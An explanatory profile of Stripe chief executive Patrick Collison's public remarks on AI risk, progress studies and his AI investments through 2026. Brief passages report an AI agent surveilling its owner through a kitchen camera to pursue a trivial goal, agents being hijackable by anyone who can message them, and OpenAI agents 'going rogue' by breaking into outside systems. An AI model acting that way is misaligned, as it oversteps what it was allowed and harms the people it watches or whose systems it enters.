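# Patrick Collison's public statements on AI risk and safety

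## Who is Patrick Collison, and why do his views on AI risk matter?

Patrick Collison, born in Limerick in 1988, is the chief executive of Stripe, the payments company he started in 2010 with his younger brother John. With the economist Tyler Cowen he launched progress studies, the study of why living standards, science and technology advance and how to make them advance faster. Since April 2025 he has also been a director of Meta, which builds some of the most capable AI models. He isn't an AI researcher, although as a schoolboy he was individual runner-up at Ireland's national science fair with an AI project. His views on AI risk matter mostly because he sells to AI companies, invests in them and helps to oversee one. He was also arguing in print for faster progress years before ChatGPT made many people wonder whether AI was moving too fast.

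A few terms recur in the argument over AI. Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm short of extinction, such as an engineered pandemic. Alignment means making AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend. AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are companies that build the most capable models. Supporters of acceleration want AI developed and spread faster, with few restraints, while supporters of caution want to slow it, limit it or tie it to safety conditions. Many people hold some of each view, for instance wanting AI adopted quickly in medicine but strict tests for the largest models.

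### Career

Stripe makes software that lets businesses take payments online. It handled about $1.9 trillion in payments in 2025, and a share sale in February 2026 valued it at $159 billion. The brothers together hold a controlling interest, so Collison answers to outside shareholders less than most chief executives do.

Much of his work outside Stripe aims to make research more productive. In April 2020 he and Cowen started Fast Grants, which funded scientists working on COVID-19. In 2021 he co-founded the Arc Institute, a nonprofit biomedical research organisation, with the bioscientists Patrick Hsu and Silvana Konermann. He married Konermann in 2022. Arc uses AI in its research, and in 2026 it published the first viral genome designed by an AI system. This work is relevant to both sides of the AI argument, because the skill that might lead to new treatments is close to the one people fear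 could be used to engineer pandemics. Also in 2026, Collison and Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, founded the Rhine Group, a policy forum and think tank.

### Progress studies

Two essays in the Atlantic explain Collison's starting point. He wrote the first, *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck* (2018), with the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen. The world has more scientists, research funding and papers than ever, and they wanted to know whether understanding has grown to match. There is no agreed scale for a discovery's importance, so they asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries in pairs, such as the neutron and the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang. In physics, 93 researchers from top departments judged 1,370 pairs. Collison and Nielsen then calculated, for each decade, how likely a discovery from that decade was to be judged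 more important than a randomly chosen one from another decade.

The physicists placed the golden age in the 1910s to the 1930s. The first decade of the century did badly, partly because the Nobel committee was still deciding what the prize was for, and once awarded it for a better way of lighting lighthouses and buoys. The comparison stops at the end of the 1980s because, by 2018, the committee had honoured only three discoveries made since 1990. Collison and Nielsen took that as a bad sign in itself. They concluded that science "has slowed enormously per dollar or hour spent" and called for a large-scale institutional response.

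The physics result is striking, but it doesn't carry over to other fields. In *Science is getting harder*, Matt Clancy points out that chemists and life scientists rated the second half of the twentieth century above the first, with no obvious trend after 1950. Clancy, whose newsletter Collison lists among the responses to progress studies, still thinks the survey supports the thesis. The number of scientists and papers rose a great deal between 1950 and 1980, so each decade's best discoveries came from a larger pool and should have looked better, but they didn't. This is a fair argument that science is producing less per dollar, which requires only flat results and rising costs, but it doesn't show that science as a whole is getting worse.

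The delay between a discovery and its Nobel is weaker evidence. Clancy finds that before the 1970s, about 90% of the papers behind a Nobel were less than twenty years old at the time of the award, and that by 2015 the figure was closer to 50%. Recent work may be less impressive, or the committee may be working through a backlog before the discoverers die. Clancy leans towards the first explanation because the committee can still act quickly. It honoured the gene-editing tool CRISPR in 2020, less than a decade after the main discoveries. He sees a similar shift towards older work in citations, but that could partly be because the workforce is ageing and keeps citing the papers it knows.

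On his website, Collison calls the second essay "in some ways a sequel" to the first. In *We Need a New Science of Progress* (2019), he and Cowen defined progress as the "combination of economic, technological, scientific, cultural, and organizational advancement" that has raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. They proposed a discipline to study it, with the aim of speeding it up. Using mostly historical evidence, they argued that progress has come in small pockets, such as Renaissance Florence, northern England in the Industrial Revolution, and now Silicon Valley for software and the Basel region for life sciences. If some places are so much better at it than others, "perhaps by orders of magnitude", then people may be able to work out why and copy the conditions. They left this as a research question, asking, for example, why Silicon Valley happened in California and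 not in Japan or Boston.

It also includes a calculation, important to this way of thinking, that shows how a small difference in annual growth can greatly change living standards over a lifetime. If living standards improve by 1% a year, children will be 35% better off than their parents by the time they grow up. At 3% a year, they will be about 2.5 times better off. These figures fit a generation of roughly thirty years, since 1.01^30 is about 1.35 and 1.03^30 is about 2.4.

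The proposal annoyed some academics. The economist Diane Coyle (2019) described "a flurry of righteous indignation" from scholars who pointed to the large body of existing work on economic progress. Cowen replied in *We need a new science of progress* (2019), on his blog Marginal Revolution, that the essay discussed its predecessors in at least nine paragraphs. Progress studies also differs from that earlier work in purpose. In *On Progress*, the Psychology of Technology Institute highlights the line that the field is "closer to medicine than biology", meaning that its practitioners are supposed to help bring about progress as well as study it. Another influence was Cowen's book *The Great Stagnation* (2011), which argued that the United States was stuck on a "technological plateau", as quoted by Jon Baskin, who interviewed him for *The Point*. Baskin presents progress studies as a response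 to that diagnosis.

Someone who accepts all this will start out favouring faster technology. Past advances account for much of what makes life better now, and the 2019 essay lists problems that remain: diseases without cures, climate change, and most of the world living far less comfortably than the rich. Growth compounds, so the losses from delay grow over time. If each research dollar buys less than it used to, spending more on the same institutions won't make up the difference. On this view, a tool that makes researchers more productive is what the world has lacked, and people who want to slow it down need to justify doing so.

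It's only a starting presumption, though. Collison and Cowen value advances because they raise living standards, which a technology that killed a large part of humanity would not do. The arithmetic about children also depends on those children being alive to benefit. So a believer in progress studies can be relaxed about AI or frightened of it, depending on how likely he thinks a disaster is and whether he thinks slowing down would prevent one. The two founding essays don't settle either question.

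### His stakes in AI

Stripe has done business with AI companies since at least March 2023, when it announced that OpenAI was using Stripe to sell its products. In September 2025 Stripe began running Instant Checkout, which lets people buy things inside ChatGPT, and published a technical standard, developed with OpenAI, for purchases by AI agents. Stripe now claims in a press release that its customers include "the vast majority of companies developing and building with AI".

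The same press release announced, on 19 August 2026, that Stripe had agreed to buy OpenRouter. OpenRouter gives software developers a single connection to more than 400 AI models from over 80 providers and sends each request to whichever model suits it on price, speed and difficulty. The companies did not disclose the price, but *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (Sun, Mascarenhas and Smith, 2026) put it above $7 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter in reported $7.5B deal* (2026) cited other reports ranging from $7.5 billion to above $8 billion, and said that the companies expected to close the deal within weeks. In the announcement, Collison called tokens, the small chunks of text that AI companies use to measure and bill for use of their models, "the central currency for companies building with AI". A business like this can be neutral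 between the labs, but it does better when people use more AI.

Collison joined Meta's board on 15 April 2025. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had interviewed him and Cowen about progress studies in 2019, and Collison had also belonged to Meta's Advisory Group, according to Axios' *Meta adds Dina Powell McCormick, Patrick Collison to board* (2025). Nothing in Meta's announcement (2025) connects the appointment with AI. Zuckerberg spoke of Collison's experience supporting businesses and entrepreneurs, and Collison called Meta one of the internet's most important platforms for businesses.

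The job still involves AI. In Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document a company sends its shareholders before the annual meeting, lead independent director Robert Kimmitt wrote that the board had overseen the company's AI strategy, including the development of frontier models. He tied this to Meta's aim of building "personal superintelligence". (Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.) The board also advised shareholders to vote against a proposal for a report on how Meta oversees its use of data for AI, saying existing oversight was enough. The proxy statement lists Collison as an independent director, a label that takes into account his ties to Meta but not to the rest of the AI industry.

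Collison has also put his own money into AI. Anysphere, which makes the AI coding assistant Cursor, raised $60 million in a round that Sacra, a private-company research firm, dates to August 2024. TechCrunch's *Anysphere, a GitHub Copilot rival, has raised $60M Series A* named Collison as a participant and put the company's value at $400 million. He didn't respond to TechCrunch's request for comment. Cursor thanked "the founders of Stripe" alongside OpenAI and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, which suggests that his brother John also invested.

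The investment has done very well on paper. According to Komo's *How much has Anysphere raised?*, SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to buy Anysphere for $60 billion in stock, 150 times its 2024 valuation, though later funding rounds will have diluted the early investors. If the deal closes and Collison has kept his shares, he will own stock in SpaceX, which has merged with Elon Musk's AI lab, xAI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has also named both Collison brothers as anchor investors in the AI investment firm he founded in 2024.

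These positions let Collison see what AI companies are selling and how fast they are growing, and as a Meta director he hears about frontier models from the people in charge of them. They also give him a financial interest in AI spreading quickly, and a hard slowdown would probably cost him money on most of them. Outsiders cannot know whether that affects what he says. However, he had published the case for faster progress by 2019, and the AI ties described here all date from 2023 or later, which suggests that his opinions did not simply follow from his investments.

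### How to read what he has said

Collison's remarks on AI appear in posts on X, interviews, company documents and a November 2026 essay on AI and human agency. Some of these are better evidence of what he thinks than others.

Collison's own views are hardest to identify in interviews, because he is often the one asking the questions. If he asks the head of an AI lab how likely extinction is, he hasn't given his own estimate, and he may raise an objection he doesn't share in order to hear the answer. His choice of questions is weak evidence of what interests him. We can attribute a view to him only when he states it as his own, as he sometimes does in the middle of a question.

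Some of his posts survive only as quotations by other people. Even an accurate quotation can omit the post he was replying to or a qualification in his next one. These quotations are therefore decent evidence of what he wrote and roughly when, but a poor guide to how strongly he meant it, particularly when the person quoting him was using the post to win an argument.

Company statements need similar care. Collison agreed to the publication of quotes attributed to him in Stripe press releases, but their purpose is to explain a deal to customers. The same caution applies to Stripe's looser talk of a "singularity", a period in which AI drives change so fast that earlier trends stop being a guide. Meta's board advises shareholders collectively, so its advice doesn't reveal what any one director argued. Investing in a fund doesn't necessarily mean agreeing with its founder's forecasts.

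Patrick's brother John Collison, Stripe's president, also gives interviews. What he says about AI is evidence of his own views, not Patrick's, even though the brothers run a company together and have made some of the same investments. A text that both of them sign counts as Patrick's as well, even if nobody outside Stripe can tell which of them wrote a given sentence.

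## What did he say about catastrophic AI risk, and about the lab leaders who fear it, from 2022 to 2024?

Most of what Collison said about AI from 2022 to 2024 comes from three long conversations: with the journalist Ezra Klein in September 2022, with OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman in May 2023, and with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel around the start of 2024. The catastrophe he discussed in most detail was an engineered pandemic. On AI itself, he mostly said that nobody knows where it's going, and he never said outright how much the fears of AI lab leaders should worry the rest of us. No posts by him on AI risk are known from this period, nor are any estimates of the probability of catastrophe, confirmed signatures on public statements, or endorsements of AI policies.

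### Before ChatGPT

His most direct remarks on existential risk are slightly older. Jason Crawford, another writer on progress, asked him about it in a conversation that commenters on the forum post *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA* had linked to by 2 June 2021. Collison granted that faster technological change isn't always better and that, past some point, it strains society. But he thought too little progress had been a problem far more often than too much, and he worried about it four or five times as much. He praised the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk and said people should take the subject seriously. He also suspected that society could deal with most of these risks fairly well without redirecting large parts of itself.

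That last belief matters more than the ratio. Collison acknowledged that existential risks are different in kind because we can't recover from them, and this would normally be a reason to give them extra weight. His weighting makes sense if the risks can be reduced with few resources, but much less sense otherwise. He was also talking about technology in general, a year and a half before ChatGPT, so he might not have given the same ratio for AI.

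In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, Klein (2022), in *We Know Shockingly Little About What Makes Humanity Prosper*, asked Collison about AI's economic effects. Klein expected AI to make things like legal contracts and logos much cheaper, and worried that the profits would flow to a few firms in a few cities. Collison could imagine two outcomes and said neither was inevitable. In one, there would be only three AI models, and everyone else would become "digital serfs". In the other, AI companies would find it hard to keep rivals out, and small firms would gain abilities that only large ones used to have.

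He thought the evidence so far favoured the second story. His example was the software company Replit's code-completion tool, which one person had built in a couple of weeks. But he pointed out that lone programmers had also written the first computer games, and that games now take enormous studios to make. He cared less about who took the largest share of the profits than about whether people's lives were getting better in absolute terms.

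Extinction didn't come up, but Klein had explicitly set aside the "sci-fi-like dimensions" of AI, so we shouldn't read much into Collison's silence. Asked what might astonish people by 2037, Collison said he'd be surprised if AI weren't on the list, along with biology and education. In a discussion of war and invention, he was also sceptical that making a society more fearful would speed up its progress. He was talking about research funding and the Cold War, but the remark may help explain why alarm doesn't come naturally to him.

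### The conversation with Altman

Collison interviewed Altman at the Sohn Investment Conference on 9 May 2023, and the video is online as the Sohn Conference Foundation's *Patrick Collison in conversation Sam Altman* (2023). The interview was friendly. Altman had been one of Stripe's first two investors, and OpenAI had recently become a Stripe customer. The speech-recognition company AssemblyAI hosts a machine transcript without speaker labels, but the context usually shows who is talking.

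Most of Collison's contributions on AI safety were questions. He asked what nuclear non-proliferation could teach us about AI. Altman proposed a global agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with authority over any system above a certain threshold. The threshold could be based on the computing power used in training or on what the system can do, which would be better but harder to measure. Developers of such systems would have to accept audits and pass safety tests before releasing anything.

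Collison then raised the objection that China wouldn't comply, so the countries that did would only be handicapping themselves. He attributed this objection to people on "the more pugilistic side", which suggests some distance from it, though he may still have agreed. Altman replied that many people who are certain about what China will do know little about China, and that nobody wants to destroy the world.

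Collison then asked Altman what discovery would change his p(doom), the usual shorthand for someone's probability that AI leads to catastrophe. This was arguably a better question than asking for the number itself, because the answer tells researchers what to work on. Altman said that everybody's figure would fall a lot if interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, became reliable enough to find and correct the part responsible for a behaviour. He didn't think the field was doing enough of this work.

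Collison called that "superficially surprising", given how many people say they're very worried about AI safety. This was the closest he came in these years to commenting on people who fear AI, and it implies a reasonable test of their sincerity, which is whether they put money and effort into the problem. Altman answered that most of the worried people spend their days on Twitter, and that the world needs more people doing technical work. Collison then pointed out that many of those listening were philanthropists, and asked what they should do if they wanted to fund interpretability. Altman suggested grants to individuals and small groups. So Collison used the occasion to steer donors towards safety research, though he made no pledge of his own.

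Collison spoke at greater length about biology. He asked how governments should regulate synthetic biology, and said it shares some of AI's problems because the equipment for making a pathogen needn't be large and is hard to monitor. Altman thought biology was much harder to control than AI, since training a powerful AI model takes huge amounts of energy and many specialised chips. He asked Collison what to do about the risk from biology.

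Collison said he had no ready answer, but he wanted treatments and vaccines that work across many variants of a disease, spare capacity to manufacture new vaccines, and faster clinical trials. These would help most against a modified version of a known disease. A completely new pathogen worried him more because the range of possibilities is presumably infinite, although there are only so many ways to get into a cell. He thought it plausible that even all of this wouldn't be enough. This is much gloomier than anything he said about AI, and he was funding research in this field.

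### Is the lab leaders' fear evidence of danger?

On 20 April 2023, Nielsen (2023), Collison's co-author on the 2018 essay about science, asked about the lab leaders more directly. He requested on Twitter the strongest public expressions of concern by senior people at major AI labs. He already knew of "unambiguous statements" by Altman and by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Nothing shows that Collison joined in. Later that spring the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

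One reason to listen to the lab leaders is that they see models before the public does. Another is that a company that says its product might kill everyone appears to be speaking against its own interest, and people normally trust such an admission more than a reassurance.

How much a lab leader's warning should raise our estimate of the danger depends on how much more likely the leader is to give it if the danger is real than if it isn't. If it's twice as likely, hearing the warning should double our odds of danger, taking someone who began at 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to about 18% (2 to 9). Five independent warnings like this would multiply the odds by 32. But if the five leaders read the same books and hire from the same small circle, their warnings should count as closer to one than to five.

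Critics say the warnings are publicity, because a technology powerful enough to end the world sounds like one investors shouldn't miss, and rules written to contain it may keep out smaller competitors. In a post from late 2024, The Obsolete Newsletter replied that if this were good business, more technology chiefs would be doing it. Elon Musk was the only current head of a Big Tech firm to explicitly call AI an existential risk. Mark Zuckerberg had described fears of an AI takeover as "more hysterical" than valid, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had compared AI to a microwave oven.

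I don't think this comparison settles much, since Nvidia and Meta already had customers and money, while a new lab has to attract both, along with researchers who could work anywhere. The dates in the newsletter are better evidence. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence in February 2015, months before OpenAI was founded. By November 2023, when he had a hugely successful product to protect, he was saying that he didn't think we'd all go extinct. If expressing fear helps a lab commercially, that was an odd time to express less of it. One commenter thought Altman had used the fear to raise support for OpenAI and dropped it once safety became expensive. The newsletter's author largely accepted that this may have happened in at least one case, but also quoted an employee of a leading lab who had discussed the matter privately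 with the people involved and found that "usually it's quite a genuine concern".

Even sincere fear may be weak evidence of danger if it's what drew people into the field. Goedecke writes in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that AI researchers have been worrying about this in print since the mid-2000s. That is a good reply to the charge that they want publicity, because there was hardly anything to publicise then, but it makes the selection problem worse. People who believed in the danger before modern AI existed didn't learn of it from what they saw inside a lab, and people who thought AI would fizzle out were unlikely to found one.

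Geoffrey Hinton's concern is harder to dismiss, because he had no AI company to promote and hadn't entered the field expecting this danger. He had believed that general AI was decades off, then changed his mind and left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely. Fortune (2026) reports that he put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. He is only one scientist and doesn't run a lab, but the best support for the argument comes from people who, like him, gave something up when they changed their minds.

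According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% p(doom) can be lab shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, takes the risk very seriously but calls the concept of p(doom) "badly misleading", because the outcome depends on choices we haven't made yet. He doubts that the arguments on either side are strong enough to settle the matter. Physicists gave up their intuitions about time because the evidence forced them to, whereas people who disagree about AI risk tend to keep the view their friends hold. If he's right, insiders know more than the rest of us about what the models can do but not much more about what will eventually happen, so their fear is a good reason not to dismiss the danger, though a poor estimate of how large it is.

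### The Patel interview

When Patel asked how he was thinking about AI, Collison said that "everyone has to be highly perplexed", because a verdict at the start of 2021 or of 2023 would have looked very different from one at the start of 2024. He thought the pseudonymous writer Gwern might have the best forecasting record since about 2019, but that most people had done badly. He therefore thought the right starting point was "some degree of humility".

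In the interview, Patel's *Patrick Collison (Stripe CEO)*, Collison said that how we feel about AI should be "very sensitive to the exact parameters of those curves". The curves are scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as developers add computing power and data. In a simple version, the error is proportional to computing power raised to a small negative exponent. With an exponent of −0.05, a millionfold increase in computing power halves the error; with −0.1, it cuts the error to a quarter. Collison said he didn't think anyone knew the true values. We also don't know what models at the far end of the curves could do, since a given prediction error doesn't translate neatly into a list of abilities.

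Collison didn't treat uncertainty about AI as a reason to assume it'll be fine, a mistake that Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* describes in criticizing his friend Tyler Cowen. He also didn't conclude that we should slow down until we can rule out disaster. When Patel suggested that competent people and new institutions would matter most in a crisis, Collison agreed that adaptability would probably become much more valuable over the next decade. Patel wanted him to be ready to run something like Fast Grants for AI, but Collison demurred and recommended hiring a real expert in whatever the problem turned out to be.

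The devil's advocacy against progress studies mentioned in the episode's description came from Patel, and Collison defended the field. Patel's objection was that the work might be futile, not that it might be dangerous. He asked how much difference a slightly better research funder can make if ideas keep getting harder to find. Collison answered that culture and organisation matter more than the total amount of money and number of people. He cited a survey of Fast Grants recipients in which 79% said they'd change their research a lot if they could spend their existing funding freely.

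Patel separately asked about the misuse of biotechnology and whether scientists should work on reducing the risks first. Collison didn't think a lack of biological knowledge was holding attackers back. He said capable people who wanted to cause terrible harm could do it with known techniques. But he saw a risk in technology that makes those techniques more accessible, such as a language model that could help anybody make and spread smallpox. He knew of no law of physics that ruled out such a model, and said "maybe, but maybe not" when considering whether the world would be fine if everyone had one.

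This is his clearest acknowledgement in these years that AI could contribute to a catastrophe, and his reasoning makes the risk more worrying than he let on. If the dangerous knowledge already exists, we are protected because few people have both the skill and the wish to use it. A model that supplies the skill removes part of that protection, even if it discovers nothing new.

Collison argued for doing more biology. He said natural pandemics are reason enough to improve our defences ("we don't need crazy AI risks to motivate this") and that research on today's diseases is close to the best preparation for a deliberate attack. That's a good argument against halting medical research, but a weaker one for releasing the smallpox model, which could arrive years before the vaccines. Nielsen's notes contain the natural objection that deep understanding is always dual-use, so we can't acquire only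 the helpful half. Collison believed the same research would help both to cure disease and to defend against attacks, but he didn't say what should happen if it helped attackers sooner.

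## Does Collison want AI to advance faster?

Collison wants businesses to adopt AI faster. In an August 2026 letter to investors, signed "Patrick, John, and Will", Stripe (2026) said that one of its two main aims was to "accelerate the diffusion of AI across the economy", meaning its spread through ordinary businesses. Someone can want that and also want the labs to take longer over their next models. Collison does not say in any known statement from 2025 or 2026 how fast the models themselves should improve.

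### When did the singularity begin?

Much of what Collison said in 2026 about AI's speed involved the word "singularity". TechSpot's *Stripe says the "singularity" began eight months ago* (2026) gives the usual meaning as the point when AI becomes smarter than humans and brings changes too fast to predict or control.

Collison made the earliest known version of his claim on TBPN, a technology talk show, on 24 February 2026. CEOInterviews' *Patrick Collison on AI singularity* quotes him as saying there was "at least a reasonable chance" that people would look back on the first quarter of 2026 as the first quarter of the singularity. TBPN Digest's *Stripe Collison brothers reveal 34% growth, tender offer* (2026) summarizes him as also allowing that this might look completely delusional in hindsight.

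His evidence came from Stripe's customers. Businesses that joined in 2023 and 2024 had grown along similar paths, but there were more newcomers in 2025 and they were doing better on average. Stripe also reported that payment volume rose 34% in 2025. (TBPN Digest calls this revenue growth, which is a mistake.)

On 29 April, at Stripe's annual conference, Stripe Sessions, Collison told Sam Altman that Stripe had "kind of arbitrarily decided" that the singularity started on 1 January, which made it day 119, according to Stripe's *A conversation with Sam Altman*. He said that several of Stripe's metrics had changed course around the turn of the year and gone "parabolic". Altman called day 119 a reasonable enough guess.

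The August letter kept the date and explained what Stripe meant by the term. Stripe had seen a large inflection in long-run trends, such as the rate at which people start new firms, and had decided to take it seriously. The letter calls the term "fuzzy" and distinguishes Stripe's use of it from "millenarian forecasts". In February Collison was guessing what historians would later conclude. By August the date was firm enough for Stripe to plan around 1 January, but the company was using the term to make a more modest claim about a change in trends.

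Collison doesn't always use "singularity" in the smaller sense, in which it began in January. Later in the conversation with Altman, he spoke of it as still to come, asking how anyone can run a ten-year investment fund with "a couple of years potentially to AGI or ASI or the singularity". (AGI is AI at roughly human level across most tasks, and ASI is superintelligence.)

### What Stripe's growth can tell us

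Stripe's net revenue rose 41% in the first half of 2026, and new platforms were joining at more than twice the previous year's rate. On 16 November, Collison sat on a panel about the pace of superintelligence adoption (San Francisco Fed, *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference*, 2026). He said there that the number of new businesses launching on Stripe each week had doubled in a year, an unprecedented rise for the company (Brown, *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*, 2026).

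All of this could be true without a singularity in the usual sense. The August letter concedes that Stripe's customers aren't a fair sample of the economy. Innovative businesses are more likely to choose Stripe, and 88% of the Forbes list of fifty leading AI companies build on it. A sample like that would show a boom even if most other firms weren't growing.

Stripe is also still small compared with the world economy. Its payment volume grew 34% in 2025 to $1.9 trillion, an increase of about $480 billion, or roughly 0.4% of world GDP. Some of that increase will have come from other payment companies, which adds nothing to total output. Payment volume also differs from GDP, which counts only final goods and services. Collison mentioned this caveat at Sessions.

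A count of new firms is even weaker evidence, because AI makes it easier to start a company that never sells much. Collison says the 2025 newcomers do better on average, which partly addresses this problem, but a few businesses can raise an average a lot. If 99 businesses out of 100 grow by 10% and the last one grows a hundredfold, the average size more than doubles even though the typical business grew by only 10%. Because Stripe has so many AI start-ups among its customers, it would be useful to know the median too.

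If the change were economy-wide, it should eventually appear in national statistics. MBI Deep Dives' *Stripe's "Singularity" and the Divergence from Adyen* notes that the US Congressional Budget Office still forecasts GDP growth below 2% for years to come. Official forecasters may have missed the change, but Stripe's data can't show that they have.

At the same Fed conference, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen offered a reason why both could be right. He argued that health care, education and housing "are not legally allowed to have rapid change", so overall productivity growth may barely rise even if technology companies advance quickly. For example, if fast-moving industries made up a fifth of the economy and their productivity growth jumped from 3% to 10% a year while the rest stayed at 1%, overall growth would rise from 1.4% to 2.8%. Economists would consider that a large gain, but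 it would not be a singularity. Andreessen may be too pessimistic about the slow industries, though. The head of Providence, a large hospital group, told the conference that AI note-taking saves some of its doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day.

Collison had discussed the same puzzle with Michael Truell, the chief executive of Cursor. Their interview, *Patrick Collison on Stripe's Early Choices, Smalltalk, and What Comes After Coding* (Collison and Truell, 2026), covers whether AI is showing up in economic productivity data, according to its summary. The venture firm a16z posted the interview on 20 February 2026, four days before the TBPN appearance, but it was a rebroadcast from Cursor's podcast. The summary doesn't give the original date or Collison's answer, so it doesn't establish whether he changed his mind about productivity that week, or how doubtful he had been.

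On TBPN he dismissed surveys in which 80% of executives saw no value from AI. According to TBPN Digest, he said the finding didn't fit how companies behave, since those that adopt AI tools don't go back. This is good evidence that the tools are useful, but weak evidence of how much value they add.

CEOInterviews also quotes him as saying that "the great stagnation seems to be over", which echoes the title of Cowen's book. This would be a much bigger claim than any about Stripe's customers. The profile loosely connects the quote with his conversations with Altman "and others", but it doesn't appear in Stripe's transcript of the Altman interview, so it's unclear where the quote comes from and what its context was.

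### Safety and risk at Stripe Sessions

Collison's questions to Altman in April were mostly about products, management and money. He came closest to discussing risk when he asked about the view that AI labs would take over more and more of the software industry, and perhaps others, until they became a "runaway and kind of hegemonic force". As with the objection about China in 2023, he presented this as other people's view. Altman replied that some labs do want that but OpenAI doesn't, and that he would like OpenAI to sell intelligence as a utility, at low margins.

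Collison himself didn't think the spending on data centres was a bubble. It looked reasonable to him relative to demand, though he added that he was no expert. This is a judgement about whether the investment will pay off, so someone who wanted AI to slow down could agree with it.

Collison began his last question to Altman by observing that some version of AI seems "kind of inevitable", then asked how Altman hoped his own involvement would change the outcome. If AI is coming anyway, there's little point in asking whether to build it, only who builds it and how. The labs' leaders often defend their work this way. But inevitability doesn't settle how soon AI arrives, since it could be certain to come and still come five years later.

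Altman, not Collison, brought up safety, in his answer. He recalled that many people had thought releasing ChatGPT was insanely dangerous, and argued that leaving AI in the hands of a small group of safety experts would have concentrated power. The interview ended before Collison could follow up.

Collison had a chance to discuss biological risk when Altman said that he was both afraid of and excited about progress in biotechnology, and that defensive biotech was about to become very important, "unfortunately". Collison instead asked when the world would have a profitable fusion reactor. Earlier in the conversation, he had advertised for a chief technology officer for the Arc Institute and praised Evo 2, its large AI model for biology. In 2023, he had spent several minutes telling Altman how he would prepare for an engineered pathogen. But a conference for payments customers is an unlikely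 place to discuss pandemics, so we can't conclude from the omission that he has stopped worrying about them.

The next day both brothers interviewed the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who now work at Meta. In Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, Friedman said that every AI lab's main project is to remove humans from the work of improving its models. He called the present "the slow part of the singularity". Self-improving AI is central to many accounts of how people could lose control of the technology, but Patrick replied with a joke about how slow it had felt.

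He then asked, "How weird is the singularity going to be?" Friedman expected years of shock, with periods of chaos. Models had begun finding bugs that had been in widely used software for decades. He thought defenders should win in the end because they can test their code before releasing it, but that attackers would exploit a lot of older software first. "Stuff's going to get hacked all the time," Patrick said matter-of-factly. This is his plainest prediction of harm from AI in either conversation.

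John asked more about the safety of AI agents. Friedman had told his personal agent to do whatever it took to make him drink more water, and the agent watched him through his kitchen camera to check. John said Friedman had built the paperclip maximizer, the AI in a well-known thought experiment that pursues a trivial goal no matter whom it harms. He also asked how companies could make agents safe enough for the public while keeping them useful. Friedman admitted today's agents are "quite unsafe", because anyone who can get a message to one may be able to take it over. Gross added that safety fears were starting to limit how fast large companies adopt AI. Patrick said he had been about to ask about business use, and asked which AI tools they found coolest.

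In a discussion of beauty, Collison said he thought the technology industry had spent years maximizing numbers without asking why it had chosen those ones. As AI increases what people can do, he said, the industry has to ask what it's for and "how do we be good stewards?" His remark leaves open whether good stewards would ever slow down.

Similarly, the August letter names two fears about AI, unemployment and centralization, and doesn't mention catastrophic risk. On centralization, it says that "nothing is foreordained" but describes the early data as encouraging. CEOInterviews' AI-assisted summary of Collison's November appearances reports him as more confident, saying that Stripe's data on new businesses leaves him unworried.

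### The calls to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI labs to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lists loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among the dangers. Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed him, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously, and the White House pushed back, according to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*.

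A brief search found no response from Patrick Collison. This is weak evidence of his opinion, because a director of Meta has reasons to keep quiet about a rival's proposal whatever he thinks of it. The Sessions conversations and the investor letter also contain no comment from him on AI regulation or on agents breaking into outside systems. The letter came out about a month after OpenAI's agents "went rogue", in TechSpot's phrase, and OpenAI slowed its development. The Fed panel in November covered cybersecurity threats, so he may have said something there, but the published quotations from him are about growth and productivity. John and Altman did discuss the problem of containing powerful models in *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, a 2026 episode of John's interview show, Cheeky Pint.

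Amodei's proposal doesn't directly contradict Stripe's aim. He wants the next models to arrive more slowly, while Stripe wants companies to use AI more, and most companies could do much more with the models they already have. The two aims are still in tension commercially. The letter attributes part of OpenRouter's growth to the "panoply of new models being launched every week", and revenue from current models helps pay for developing new ones.

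### Would faster be better?

John Collison has argued for speed more openly than his brother. Interviewing Amodei, he suggested that over-regulation might be the larger risk. That concern has some merit, because the harm done by delay is easy to overlook. People notice when a new product kills someone, but those who die waiting for a cure seldom know it could have come sooner. Amodei feels this harm too. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

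In his essay *On Progress and Prosperity*, Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, objects to the emphasis on speed. He argues that material progress has a limit, so going faster only changes when we reach it, and that it matters far more whether we reach a good long-run future.

This concerns a much longer timescale than the August letter, which it seems to flatly contradict. The letter says there is "no ceiling on the size of the global economy" and invites investors to imagine one worth a quadrillion dollars. That is a little less than ten times today's world economy, and growth of 3% a year would produce a tenfold rise in about 78 years. Growth of 2% a year for ten thousand years would multiply the economy by about 10^86, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Growth therefore has to stop at some point,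 but that point is too far away for any business to need to plan for it.

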